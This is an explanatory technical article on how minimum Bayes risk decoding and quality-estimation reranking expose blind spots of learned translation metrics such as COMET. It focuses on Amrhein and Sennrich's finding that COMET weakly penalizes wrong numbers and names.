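# Blind spots of learned translation metrics exposed by metric-driven decoding

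## Learned metrics and decoders that choose by them

A machine translation metric is a program that scores translations so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read every output. The older metrics still in wide use, BLEU and chrF, are called lexical metrics because they count how many word or character sequences a translation shares with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source sentence. Since 2020 researchers have increasingly used learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict the score a person would give. Learned metrics agree with human judges better than lexical ones do, partly because they can give a good translation a high score even when its wording differs from the reference.

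Developers soon began using learned metrics to choose translations as well as evaluate them. A translation model can produce hundreds of translations of one sentence, and a decoder, the procedure that settles on the final output, can keep the one a metric scores highest. Translations chosen this way are often better, but some are chosen despite a wrong year, a misspelt name or a missing clause, because the error barely lowers their score. A blind spot is a kind of error that a metric penalizes far less than its effect on meaning warrants, and a decoder that searches for high scores tends to expose blind spots.

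### How COMET arrives at a number

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, described the learned metric that the first work on these errors examined. Its regression version takes three inputs: the source sentence, the machine translation and a reference. XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in many languages, converts each of them into vectors, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer of the network. COMET mixes the layers with learned weights and averages over the tokens, which leaves a single vector per sentence: x for the source, h for the translation and r for the reference. It then joins six pieces end to end:

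[h; r; h ⊙ x; h ⊙ r; |h − x|; |h − r|]

The sign ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and the bars denote the absolute difference between matching entries. A small feed-forward network, the regression layer, maps this long vector to one number. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between that number and a human rating.

A translation with one changed digit differs from the correct version in only a token or two out of perhaps thirty, so averaging the token vectors may give nearly the same result for both. The regression layer has to learn from ratings that this small difference is serious, and the ratings may include few examples of it. The architecture therefore makes it plausible that the metric responds weakly to changed digits, but only tests can show whether a given version does.

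COMET is a reference-based metric. A quality estimation (QE) metric receives only the source and the translation, which lets developers use it where no reference exists. The main families look like this:

| Metric | What it receives | How it scores | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF, chrF++ | translation, reference | counts shared words or characters | higher |
| BLEURT | translation, reference | regression on human ratings | higher |
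| COMET | source, translation, reference | regression on human ratings | higher |
| CometKiwi | source, translation | QE relative of COMET | higher |
| xCOMET | source, translation, optional reference | marks error spans and gives a score | higher |
| MetricX | source and/or reference, translation | predicts an error penalty | lower |

Scores from MetricX, Google's family of metrics, are easy to misread because a higher score means a worse translation. They ran from 0 to 25 until *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) removed the upper limit to suit longer texts. Since the 2024 version, a single MetricX model has scored translations both with and without a reference. BERTScore, which also appears in the experiments below, falls between the lexical and the learned metrics because it compares vectors from a pretrained language model but is not trained on human ratings.

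### The ratings behind the scores

Most public ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for metrics. Three rating methods matter here because researchers use the resulting ratings to train metrics and to check them.

In direct assessment (DA), a rater reads a translation and scores it as a whole from 0 to 100. Juraska and colleagues note that WMT has DA scores for 2015 to 2023 in nearly 50 language pairs, mostly from non-experts.

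In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters, usually professional translators, mark each error and label its type and severity, and the score is the sum of the penalties. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets the penalty at 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Raters marked at most five errors per segment, so scores ran from 0 (perfect) to 25. These penalties also give a rough yardstick for blind spots. A wrong year would normally count as a major error (5 points), so an otherwise flawless sentence with a wrong year should score worse than a correct one with three slightly awkward phrases (3 points).

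*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA, a protocol that combines the error marking of MQM with the overall score of direct assessment. Raters mark each faulty span as minor or major, without classifying the error by type, and then score the translation from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. On English–German output, ESA ranked systems about as well as a repeated MQM campaign did, cost less, and didn't require MQM specialists.

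The first COMET regression models learned from MQM scores and the amount of editing a translation needed. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) added a version trained on DA. The choice of ratings shapes what a metric can learn. A single DA score does not show which word was wrong, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that DA favours fluency over accuracy. MQM ratings can vary widely between raters. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated an MQM campaign with different professionals, the new raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original WMT raters had marked 3.37 in the same translations.

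Part of the difficulty is that raters usually see one translation at a time, and a wrong digit in a smooth sentence is easy to miss. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed annotators several translations of the same text side by side. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7. The average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17 on a 100-point scale, which is still a lot of disagreement.

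### Two ways to choose by a metric

Standard decoding consults no metric. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step, and beam search keeps a handful of promising partial translations, in both cases looking for a sentence that the translation model finds probable. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding starts from another idea: pick the translation with the highest expected score over all the references that human translators might write. Nobody has that full set of references. The decoder therefore samples translations from the model and lets them stand in as pseudo-references. With x as the source sentence, C as the candidate pool, S as the set of pseudo-references and u as the utility metric, the metric being maximized, the rule is

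y* = argmax over h in C of (1/|S|) Σ over s in S of u(x, h, s)

MBR decoding scores each candidate against every pseudo-reference, averages those scores to get the candidate's MBR score, and outputs the candidate with the highest MBR score. The same samples usually serve as both candidates and pseudo-references.

A small example shows how a wrong year can win. All the scores in it are invented. The German source is "Das Museum öffnete 1987 und zieht jedes Jahr viele Besucher an", and the model has produced four candidates:

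- A: "The museum opened in 1987 and pulls every year many visitors."
- B: "The museum opened in 1978 and attracts many visitors every year."
- C: "The museum opened 1987 and draws many visitors each year."
- D: "Opened in 1987, the museum has every year much visit."

| Candidate | vs. A | vs. B | vs. C | vs. D | MBR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| **B (wrong year)** | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.78 | **0.86** |
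| C | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

B wins, although three of the four pseudo-references have the right year. An MQM rater would probably deduct five points from B for the wrong year and one point from C for the missing "in". Suppose the metric deducted a further p whenever two years differed. B would lose p in three of its four comparisons and C in only one, so B's average would drop by 0.75p and C's by 0.25p. C would overtake B if p exceeded 0.04. The majority with the correct year can influence the choice only if the metric's score responds to a difference in years. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found real cases of this kind among the translations that COMET selected.

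QE reranking is simpler. It drops the pseudo-references and gives each candidate one score from a QE metric:

y* = argmax over h in C of QE(x, h)

Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, sampled 1,024 candidates per sentence and compared MBR using COMET with reranking using CometKiwi, both in their 2022 versions. At that size, MBR needs about a million pairwise scores per sentence, while reranking needs 1,024. But reranking scores each candidate separately, so it loses any check the other samples could supply. If the QE metric gives 1978 and 1987 nearly the same score against the source, samples with the correct year can't lower the score of one with the wrong year.

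### Why the winner's score is too high

Write a candidate's score as a sum:

score = quality + metric error

The error is positive when the metric scores a translation too high and negative when it scores one too low. Even if the errors average zero across all candidates, their average is positive among the winners, because a positive error helps a candidate win.

In a simplified model, quality and error vary independently among the candidates, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The top scorer out of 100 candidates then scores on average about 3.5 points higher than the typical candidate, and half of that lead is quality and half is error. With 1,000 candidates the lead grows to about 4.6 points, split the same way. Selection therefore improves translations in this model, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. The split depends on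 the ratio of the variances. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.5, error makes up four fifths of the lead.

Close contests of that kind are common now that systems are good. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took eight translations of each text from systems in the 2025 competition and measured how often the translation a metric scored highest was also the one human raters scored highest. Random choice would match the raters 12.5% of the time. From English to Chinese, six versions of CometKiwi and MetricX matched them between 14% and 18% of the time. Noise in the human scores explains some of this low agreement, but large language models that compared the translations in pairs did better on the same texts, reaching up to 22% for Chinese and 37% for Russian, so the ratings contained information that the metrics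 missed. The eight translations came from different systems, and results may differ for translations sampled from one model.

MBR averages a candidate's scores over many pseudo-references, which cancels only some of the errors in those scores. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* that, taken over all candidates, the squared error of the averaged score equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus their spread around that average. Averaging therefore helps when a candidate scores too high against one pseudo-reference and too low against another, because the spread is large. If the candidate scores too high by the same amount against every pseudo-reference, the spread is zero and averaging removes none of the error. A blind spot is much closer to this second case. For example, the penalty for a wrong year is too small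 against each pseudo-reference that has the right one, so adding more of them doesn't correct it.

*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much choosing translations by one metric raises that metric compared with others. The experiment translated the WMT 2022 English–German test set with M2M100, a fairly small multilingual model, using 256 candidates and 256 pseudo-references per sentence. Choosing by COMET raised the COMET score from 75.1 to 83.1, while BLEU fell from 23.2 to 22.7. CometKiwi rose by 4.9 points, BLEURT by 3.3, BERTScore by 0.9 and chrF by 0.5. These gains are not directly comparable because the scales differ, and CometKiwi is too closely related to COMET to serve as an independent check. Changing the utility metric gives clearer evidence. Choosing by BLEURT raised BLEURT by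 7.4 points and COMET by only 2.0, so each metric gained far more when it was used for selection than when the other was.

The fall in BLEU does not by itself show that the translations got worse. BLEU rewards wording shared with the reference, so it can fall when a metric that tolerates paraphrase picks more paraphrases. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, scored one professional English–German translation against another and got a BLEU of 31.5, below the 34.3 of ordinary beam search output. When they selected translations by BLEURT, BLEU fell to 29.2, but professional raters gave the selected translations fewer penalty points. Soetedjo and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their figures show that the metrics diverge but not how much of COMET's eight-point gain a reader would notice.

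Their proposed remedy treats the table of candidate-by-reference scores as a noisy signal. It breaks the table into components by singular value decomposition, rebuilds it from the strongest one, two or three, and chooses a candidate using the rebuilt scores. With BLEURT as the utility metric and one component, BLEURT fell by 1.0 point and BLEU rose by 0.6. With COMET as the utility metric, COMET and BLEU each changed by less than 0.2 points with one or two components. In the one-component setting, the choice stayed the same, or scored the same, for roughly 1,780 of 2,037 sentences. The identity above suggests a reason. A candidate that is overrated against every pseudo-reference has a consistently high row in the table, and the strongest components preserve consistent rows. The method can therefore filter out erratic scores, but it cannot distinguish a shared mistake from real agreement.

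Selection is also limited as a way to detect a metric's blind spots, because the decoder can only return translations that are in the candidate pool. In the experiment with M2M100, even a decoder that could consult the human reference would have reached a COMET score of at most 85.8. Similarly, if the translation model never writes a wrong year, the decoder will never choose one, even if the metric barely penalizes wrong years. Finding no errors in the selected translations is therefore weak evidence that a metric is sound. If every candidate shares an error, the decoder has no error-free alternative to reject. The metric may also overrate a candidate that still ranks second and so does not appear in the output.

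A wrong year in the output does not prove that the metric has a blind spot. The chosen translation may have been better in other respects, or the metric may have misjudged it because it was comparing one machine translation with another, which it was not trained to do. Amrhein and Sennrich raised this second possibility. It matters because a fault that appears only when machine translations serve as pseudo-references would affect MBR decoding but not ordinary evaluation against human references.

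## Wrong numbers and names in the translations COMET selects

MBR decoding selects translations with the traits its utility metric rewards, and this is clearest in their length. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) sampled up to 100 translations per sentence and chose among them with BLEU, METEOR (another lexical metric) and several versions of chrF. chrF combines precision, the share of the translation's character sequences that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. The chrF versions give the clearest comparison because they differ only in β, which sets how much recall counts. Longer translations tend to cover more of the reference, so a high β should favour long output and a low β short output.

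On German–French, the translations chosen by chrF got longer as β increased. They averaged 18.0 tokens with β at 0.5, 19.4 at 1, 20.9 at 2 and 21.9 at 3, while the human references averaged 20.2. The translation model was the same each time, so the differences came from the metric. Müller and Sennrich also tried to cancel the length bias by scoring every pair of samples in both directions, which swaps precision and recall, and combining the two scores. The resulting translations averaged 19.4 tokens, still shorter than the references.

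If a metric's bias toward short sentences shows up in the translations it selects, a failure to penalize wrong years should too. Amrhein and Sennrich applied this reasoning to COMET a year later. However, MBR decoding rarely selects certain kinds of bad translation.

### Which bad candidates agreement filters out

Beam search can fail badly when a wrong translation is very probable but unlike the other probable ones. For example, a copy of the source sentence can be the most probable string even when the model rarely produces it, because a copy is a single string, while the probability of a correct translation is spread over many wordings. MBR decoding compares each candidate with all the samples, and a copy resembles only other copies, so it scores poorly when copies are rare.

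To estimate roughly how much protection this gives, suppose that a share c of the samples are copies, a copy scores 1 against another copy and 0 against a real translation, and two real translations score m against each other on average. The MBR score of a copy is then about c, and that of a typical real translation is about (1 − c)m. If m is 0.5, the real translation scores higher as long as copies make up less than a third of the samples.

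Müller and Sennrich tested this by adding copies to the training data of their translation models. When copies made up about 10% of the training examples, beam search returned a copy for around 50% of sentences and MBR decoding for fewer than 10%. They found a similar effect for hallucinations, which are common when a model translates unfamiliar kinds of text. A German–English model trained on medical texts hallucinated less with MBR decoding than with beam search when translating software manuals, laws, subtitles and the Koran. They counted an output as a hallucination only if it shared almost no character sequences with the reference, so the result doesn't cover otherwise sound translations that added a false detail.

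All of their utility metrics were lexical. Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, used the 2022 version of COMET instead. They worked with two 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. They made small changes to English sentences, such as a misspelling or an extra word at the start, and counted a hallucination when the translation changed drastically. The table gives the percentage of sentences affected.

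| Model and target language | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET | Reranking with CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Czech | 10.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA, Ukrainian | 21.2 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Alpaca, Czech | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Alpaca, Ukrainian | 5.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

COMET therefore filters out hallucinations too, but agreement among the samples can't be the only reason. QE reranking doesn't use agreement, yet it left fewer hallucinations than MBR decoding in three of the four cases. Much of the protection seems to come from having several candidates and a metric that can detect when a translation is unrelated to its source. Agreement did help with Alpaca's Ukrainian translations, where reranking also raised the share in the wrong language from 13.6% to 17.1%, while MBR decoding lowered it to 10.7%.

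A later experiment with a stronger translation model supports the same conclusion. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, collected 16,843 sentences on which the model ALMA-7B-R had hallucinated and generated 40 new candidates for each. They compared several ways of choosing a replacement, including MBR decoding with COMET. The best method reranked the candidates using LaBSE, a model that measures how close two sentences in different languages are in meaning, and found an acceptable replacement for 16,612 of the sentences (98.6%). The detector that judged the replacements also measures closeness in meaning across languages, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

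By 2026, at least one team found this protection less useful. In *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) tried MBR decoding in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. Their 2025 system normally held back words until successive attempts at the sentence agreed. When they removed this safeguard, greedy decoding and beam search drifted into unrelated text and the runs failed, but MBR decoding with 64 samples finished with each of the four utility metrics they tried. They credit it with reducing both hallucinated and empty output. They still left it out of the 2026 system, which uses a newer language model, Qwen 3.5. With that model, choosing among 32 samples by chrF gave an xCOMET score of 89.55, against 89.57 for greedy decoding, and raised the delay from 3.4 to 4.9 seconds.

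The calculation above implies that choosing by agreement is limited when enough samples share an error, because those samples support one another. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports this for translations in the wrong language. Choosing by agreement under COMET removed fewer than half of these cases.

MBR decoding can select translations with wrong numbers for a different reason. In the museum example, a candidate with the wrong year otherwise resembles the other samples, so a small penalty for the year hardly lowers its MBR score.

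### The 2022 experiment with COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich trained two base-size Transformer models, one to translate from German to English and one from English to German. Both were trained on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each test sentence, they sampled 100 translations, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. COMET's language model had to process each sample only once, and the small regression layer then scored the 10,000 pairs.

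The test sentences came from the WMT 2021 news task, with 1,000 from German to English and 1,002 from English to German. This set has two human translations of every sentence, which gave the experiment a measure of how much two correct translations differ. It was also newer than the ratings used to train the two COMET versions under test:

- wmt20-comet-da, trained to predict direct assessment scores (the DA model below)
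- wmt21-comet-mqm, trained to predict MQM scores (the MQM model below)

They began by reading the translations that COMET chose next to those that chrF++ chose from the same samples. One German sentence says that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, three years after it was founded:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Schon drei Jahre nach der Gründung verließ Green die Band 1970. |
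| Chosen by chrF++ | Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970. |
| Chosen by COMET | Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980. |

The translation selected with chrF++ has the right year but a clumsy opening that follows the German word for word. The one selected with COMET has the wrong year but reads more smoothly, so a reader without the source would probably prefer it.

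The second example is an English headline about a death in Algeria, which quotes President Tebboune. chrF++'s choice of German translation spells his name correctly, while COMET's choice has "Tebboene". Both contain the same grammatical error, "einen Patriot" instead of "einen Patrioten", so COMET's choice has no visible advantage to offset the misspelling in the part of the sentence shown in the paper.

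In cases like these, most of the 100 samples had the correct number or name, so the decoder had better candidates to choose from and most of the pseudo-references contradicted the error.

### Counting the mismatches

Amrhein and Sennrich counted errors automatically because a few examples could be accidents. For numbers, a script searched the source and the translation for digits and measured the overlap with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of numbers in the translation that also occur in the source) and recall (the share of numbers in the source that also occur in the translation). Because the script compared each translation with the source, they could score the human translations in the same way.

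To find people's names, they used spaCy, a language-processing library. Its German and English models may not find the same names, so the script compared the names in the translation with those in the human reference, not the source. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Translation | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
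|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.24 | 93.46 | – | – |
| Second human translation | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with the DA model | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| MBR with the MQM model | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |

The human translations score below 100 because the script counts some correct translations as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm" and "fifteen" for "15". Beam search scores higher on numbers than either human translation, presumably because people convert times and spell out numbers more often than a translation model does.

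Beam search also does better on numbers than every form of MBR decoding. Random sampling sometimes draws an improbable digit that beam search would avoid, so the candidate pool contains more wrong numbers. BLEU and chrF++ are therefore a fairer baseline for COMET than beam search, because they were used to select from samples of the same models. The MQM model does at least 9 points worse than they do in both directions, but the DA model trails the weaker of the two lexical metrics by only 0.9 points from German to English and 2.2 points from English to German.

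With gaps that small, false alarms could matter. A metric that tolerates paraphrase might simply choose "fifteen" more often. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked by hand every number that the script had flagged in the MBR output. False alarms made up around 3% of all numbers whichever metric did the choosing. The genuine errors, over both directions together, were:

| Utility metric | Numbers that were really wrong |
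|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| DA model | 7.2% |
| MQM model | 16.6% |

The experiment's strongest result is the increase in wrong numbers. Out of every 1,000 numbers, choosing translations by the DA model left about 27 more wrong than choosing by a lexical metric, and choosing by the MQM model left about 120 more. Paraphrase does not explain the difference.

The evidence on names is weaker. Nobody checked the flagged names by hand, and some of the mismatches must be harmless, since even the second human translation matched the reference only about three quarters of the time. From German to English, the DA model's score of 65.33 is between those of BLEU and chrF++, so there is no sign of a special problem with names. From English to German, it scores about 8 points below both. The MQM model scores below both lexical metrics in both directions.

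### Choosing by human references instead

These figures don't show whether COMET penalizes wrong numbers too little in general or only when machine translations are used as the reference.

Amrhein and Sennrich separated the two with an oracle experiment. They kept the samples as candidates but replaced the 100 pseudo-references with the two human translations, then chose the sample that each metric scored as closest to them. A real decoder could not do this because it would need the human translations in advance, but the experiment uses each metric as its developers intended. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score with pseudo-references first and with human references second.

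| Utility metric | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 91.22 → 91.91 | 93.43 → 93.64 | 67.59 → 69.54 | 62.44 → 63.59 |
| BLEU | 93.88 → 90.77 | 91.37 → 92.05 | 65.14 → 65.73 | 62.50 → 60.16 |
| DA model | 90.34 → 90.83 | 89.14 → 88.79 | 65.33 → 65.64 | 54.17 → 56.41 |
| MQM model | 82.35 → 91.35 | 77.10 → 86.01 | 58.15 → 64.75 | 53.31 → 55.98 |

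The MQM model gains about 9 points on numbers in both directions, so much of its failure came from the noisy pseudo-references. Its error rate of 16.6% therefore describes MBR decoding with that model, not how the model behaves in ordinary evaluation against human references. The DA model hardly changes on numbers, so pseudo-references were not its main problem.

After this correction, COMET no longer stands out from German to English, where all four metrics score between 90.8 and 91.9 on numbers. From English to German, both COMET models still score 3 to 8 points below the lexical metrics on numbers and roughly 4 to 8 points below them on names. The smaller gaps call for some caution. BLEU's number score fell by 3 points from German to English when it was given better references, which has no obvious explanation and suggests that shifts of this size can arise by chance.

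The paper does not explain why the MQM model did so much worse than the DA model. The human references in the oracle experiment are better written than the samples and also contain fewer wrong numbers, and either difference could have helped. Wrong years among the pseudo-references reduce the penalty for a candidate with a wrong year, and clumsy pseudo-references may produce erratic scores that outweigh the small penalty for a wrong number.

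Newer metrics may also mishandle faulty references. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, kept machine translations fixed and damaged the references, for example by replacing names with other names. A wrong name in the reference should lower the score of a translation that has the right one. Instead, the score rose in 27% of segments with xCOMET-XXL and in 23% with MetricX-24-XXL, the largest model of the 2024 MetricX family. If the same holds for pseudo-references, samples with the correct name would often fail to lower the score of a candidate with the wrong one.

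GPT-5.5, a language model, wrote the altered references for this part of the test, and they probably differ from the originals in more than the names. chrF scores rose in 98% of segments, by 43 points on average. Swapping names cannot cause such a rise, because it should reduce the number of character sequences that the reference shares with the translation. The learned metrics may have responded to the other differences, so the figures of 27% and 23% are only weak evidence about names.

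### How far the finding reaches

In the WMT 2021 metrics task, COMET mostly preferred a correct human translation to one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that a real candidate pool seldom contains a perfect translation and a copy of it with one flaw, because candidates differ in many ways at once. A very small penalty for a wrong number is enough to separate two translations that are otherwise equally good, but a modest difference in fluency outweighs it. To measure the penalty directly, Amrhein and Sennrich also changed single digits and letters in otherwise fixed translations, and found that COMET's score moved less than it did for similar changes to ordinary nouns.

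The experiment covers one language pair and one family of metrics, so it can't show whether BLEURT or MetricX had the same weakness, or whether COMET had it in other languages. German and English also share an alphabet and write most names the same way. Names that change script, as from English to Russian, are harder for a metric to compare, and the experiment didn't test them.

The translation models were modest even for 2022, and random samples from them contained many errors that a stronger system would not make. With better candidates, COMET would select wrong numbers less often, but its low sensitivity to them would change less. Amrhein and Sennrich accept that this weakness may matter less when COMET evaluates beam search output, which has fewer wrong numbers, although they cite 2021 work in which commercial systems still mistranslated numbers under beam search.

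More recent systems still make such errors. *Do Not Change Me* (2025) tested how well translation systems preserve items that should stay unchanged, such as emojis. Of the systems compared, Google Translate was the most likely to get a single character wrong. Other recurring errors included dropped characters and missing items. A metric can therefore still select candidates with small errors like these, though the study did not test how any metric scores them.

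Amrhein and Sennrich chose to count errors in numbers and names after noticing them while reading translations. They also mention polarity errors, where a translation says "is" for "is not" or the reverse, and German compound nouns that make no sense. They counted neither, so their evidence on negation is only anecdotal. Kanojia and colleagues cite the experiment as also selecting translations in the wrong language, but Amrhein and Sennrich's 2022 paper reports none.

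## How much a wrong digit or name changes the score

Amrhein and Sennrich measured how much one wrong digit lowers a COMET score, which can't be determined from the errors that survive selection. Their sensitivity analysis changes one detail of a translation at a time. They used the DA model, wmt20-comet-da, because COMET's developers recommended it at the time, and left out the MQM model.

### One edit at a time

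The analysis starts from the human reference translation of each test sentence. Amrhein and Sennrich computed its MBR score against the 100 samples from the decoding experiment, made one edit to it and scored it again against the same samples. The source and the pseudo-references stay fixed, so any change in the score comes from the edit:

change = MBR score of the edited translation − MBR score of the original

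Each edit changed a number, a name or, for comparison, a randomly chosen noun. It added a character at a random position, deleted one, substituted one, or replaced the whole item. In the museum sentence, substituting a digit might turn 1987 into 1937, and substituting a letter might turn "museum" into "musaum". The table gives the average change in COMET's score.

| Direction and edit | Numbers | Names | Nouns |
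|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, add | −0.047 | −0.054 | −0.255 |
| German to English, delete | −0.048 | −0.044 | −0.214 |
| German to English, substitute | −0.024 | −0.056 | −0.270 |
| German to English, replace whole item | −0.064 | −0.122 | −0.320 |
| English to German, add | −0.024 | −0.053 | −0.160 |
| English to German, delete | −0.037 | −0.044 | −0.113 |
| English to German, substitute | −0.011 | −0.064 | −0.180 |
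| English to German, replace whole item | −0.040 | −0.103 | −0.347 |
| **Average** | **−0.037** | **−0.068** | **−0.232** |

On average, editing a noun lowered the score about six times as much as editing a number and more than three times as much as editing a name. Substituting a digit lowered the score less than any other edit.

In German-to-English translation, COMET deducted 11 times as much for one wrong letter in a noun as for one wrong digit in a number. A reader would want something close to the reverse. A misspelled noun is usually obvious, and the reader can still tell which word was meant, but a number with one wrong digit looks like any other number, so the reader has no reason to doubt it.

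Some of that gap may come from COMET's sensitivity to misspellings. Replacing the whole noun or number avoids this problem because the new noun is spelled correctly, and from German to English, replacing a noun still lowered the score five times as much as replacing a number. However, a random noun can make a sentence absurd, which a random number seldom does, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of changed meaning from that of lost plausibility.

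### What the penalties amount to

COMET's points have no natural unit, so Amrhein and Sennrich also scored three controls against the same samples. Each one replaced the whole reference translation:

| Control | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | +0.022 | −0.014 |
| Untranslated copy of the source | −0.593 | −1.449 |
| Unrelated sentence | −1.277 | −1.560 |

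COMET scored the two human translations about equally on average and gave much lower scores to the copy and the unrelated sentence. The samples were therefore good enough as pseudo-references to expose gross errors, and the small penalties for wrong numbers don't mean the scores were insensitive to errors in general.

So that different metrics can be compared, the percentages in the next table are each average loss as a share of the loss for an unrelated sentence. BLEU and chrF++ are on a scale from 0 to 100.

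| Metric | Numbers | Names | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | −0.037 (2.6%) | −0.068 (4.8%) | −0.232 (16%) |
| BLEU | −1.69 (25%) | −1.70 (25%) | −1.05 (16%) |
| chrF++ | −1.32 (5.5%) | −2.31 (9.7%) | −1.41 (5.9%) |

BLEU drops more for wrong numbers and names than for wrong nouns, the opposite of COMET. chrF++ drops most for wrong names, and slightly less for wrong numbers than for wrong nouns.

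Neither lexical metric takes into account what a number means. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that the difference comes from how often the edited item matched the samples before the edit. A noun may have several good translations, and if a sample uses a different one, altering the noun does not lower BLEU and lowers chrF++ only a little. A number usually has only one form, so most samples contain it and the edit breaks a match. Numbers also tend to be short, so an edit affects fewer character sequences, which may explain the smaller loss in chrF++.

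### When better wording outweighs a wrong digit

Substituting a digit lowered the score by 0.024 on average in German-to-English translation. A candidate with a wrong digit therefore beats a correct one if the rest of its wording raises its score by more than 0.024. The two human translations of a single sentence differed in score by 0.111 on average, more than four times the drop from a wrong digit. Their average scores across all sentences were about the same only because each translation scored higher on some sentences.

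When two candidates also differ in wording, the penalty for a wrong digit has little effect on which one scores higher. A simplified model assumes that the score differences due to wording are normally distributed around zero, with an average size of 0.111, and are independent of the digit. A candidate with a wrong digit would then beat a correct one 43% of the time, compared with 50% if COMET ignored the digit. If a wrong digit lowered the score as much as a wrong letter in a noun (0.270), the figure would be 3%.

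If 10 of 100 such candidates had a wrong digit, the top scorer would have a wrong digit about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. In this model, selecting by COMET score therefore removes fewer than half of the wrong digits that random choice would let through, while a penalty of 0.270 would remove practically all of them. Random samples probably vary more in quality than two professional translations do, which would make the penalty for a wrong digit matter even less.

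### Better references, larger penalties

The penalties might be small only because the pseudo-references were poor, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the analysis with the two human translations in place of the 100 samples, as in the oracle experiment. They edited the beam search output instead of the human reference, which was now one of the texts used for comparison.

| Texts compared with | Numbers | Names | Nouns |
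|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 |
| Two human translations | −0.068 | −0.123 | −0.360 |

The penalties for numbers and names nearly doubled, but the penalty for nouns also rose and was still more than five times the penalty for numbers. Substituting a digit lowered the score by 0.041 from German to English and by 0.019 from English to German. The imbalance remains when COMET is given the kind of reference it was designed for, so noisy pseudo-references can't fully explain it. It is less certain how much of the increase came from the better references, because the edited text also changed.

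### Why COMET passed a test on swapped numbers

An earlier test seemed to show that COMET handles numbers well. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, took Chinese news texts with two human translations into English. They used one translation as the reference and damaged the other, for example by swapping numbers. Each metric then scored the damaged and the intact version, and the intact one should have scored higher. They summarized the results as

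τ = (correct preferences − wrong preferences) / (correct preferences + wrong preferences)

so that a metric that is always right gets 1 and one that guesses gets about 0. On swapped numbers, the COMET version trained on MQM scores reached 0.993, which means that it preferred the intact translation more than 99% of the time. chrF reached 0.899 and sentence-level BLEU 0.715, or about 86% correct. Yet when Amrhein and Sennrich used a COMET model trained on MQM scores for decoding, it left far more wrong numbers in the output than BLEU did.

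Both results can be true because the WMT test records only which version scores higher, so a metric that deducts 0.001 for a wrong number does as well on it as one that deducts 0.5. In the simplified model above, a metric that deducts 0.024 would always choose correctly between versions that are otherwise identical, but only 57% of the time between candidates that also differ in wording.

COMET gives a lower score for nearly every swapped number, but the drop is small. BLEU misses some swaps, probably because the reference writes the number differently, for example as a word, so the correct number wouldn't have matched either. When the correct number does match the reference, swapping it lowers BLEU a lot. The comparison isn't exact, since the WMT test covered Chinese to English, while the sensitivity analysis used German and English and the version of COMET trained on direct assessment.

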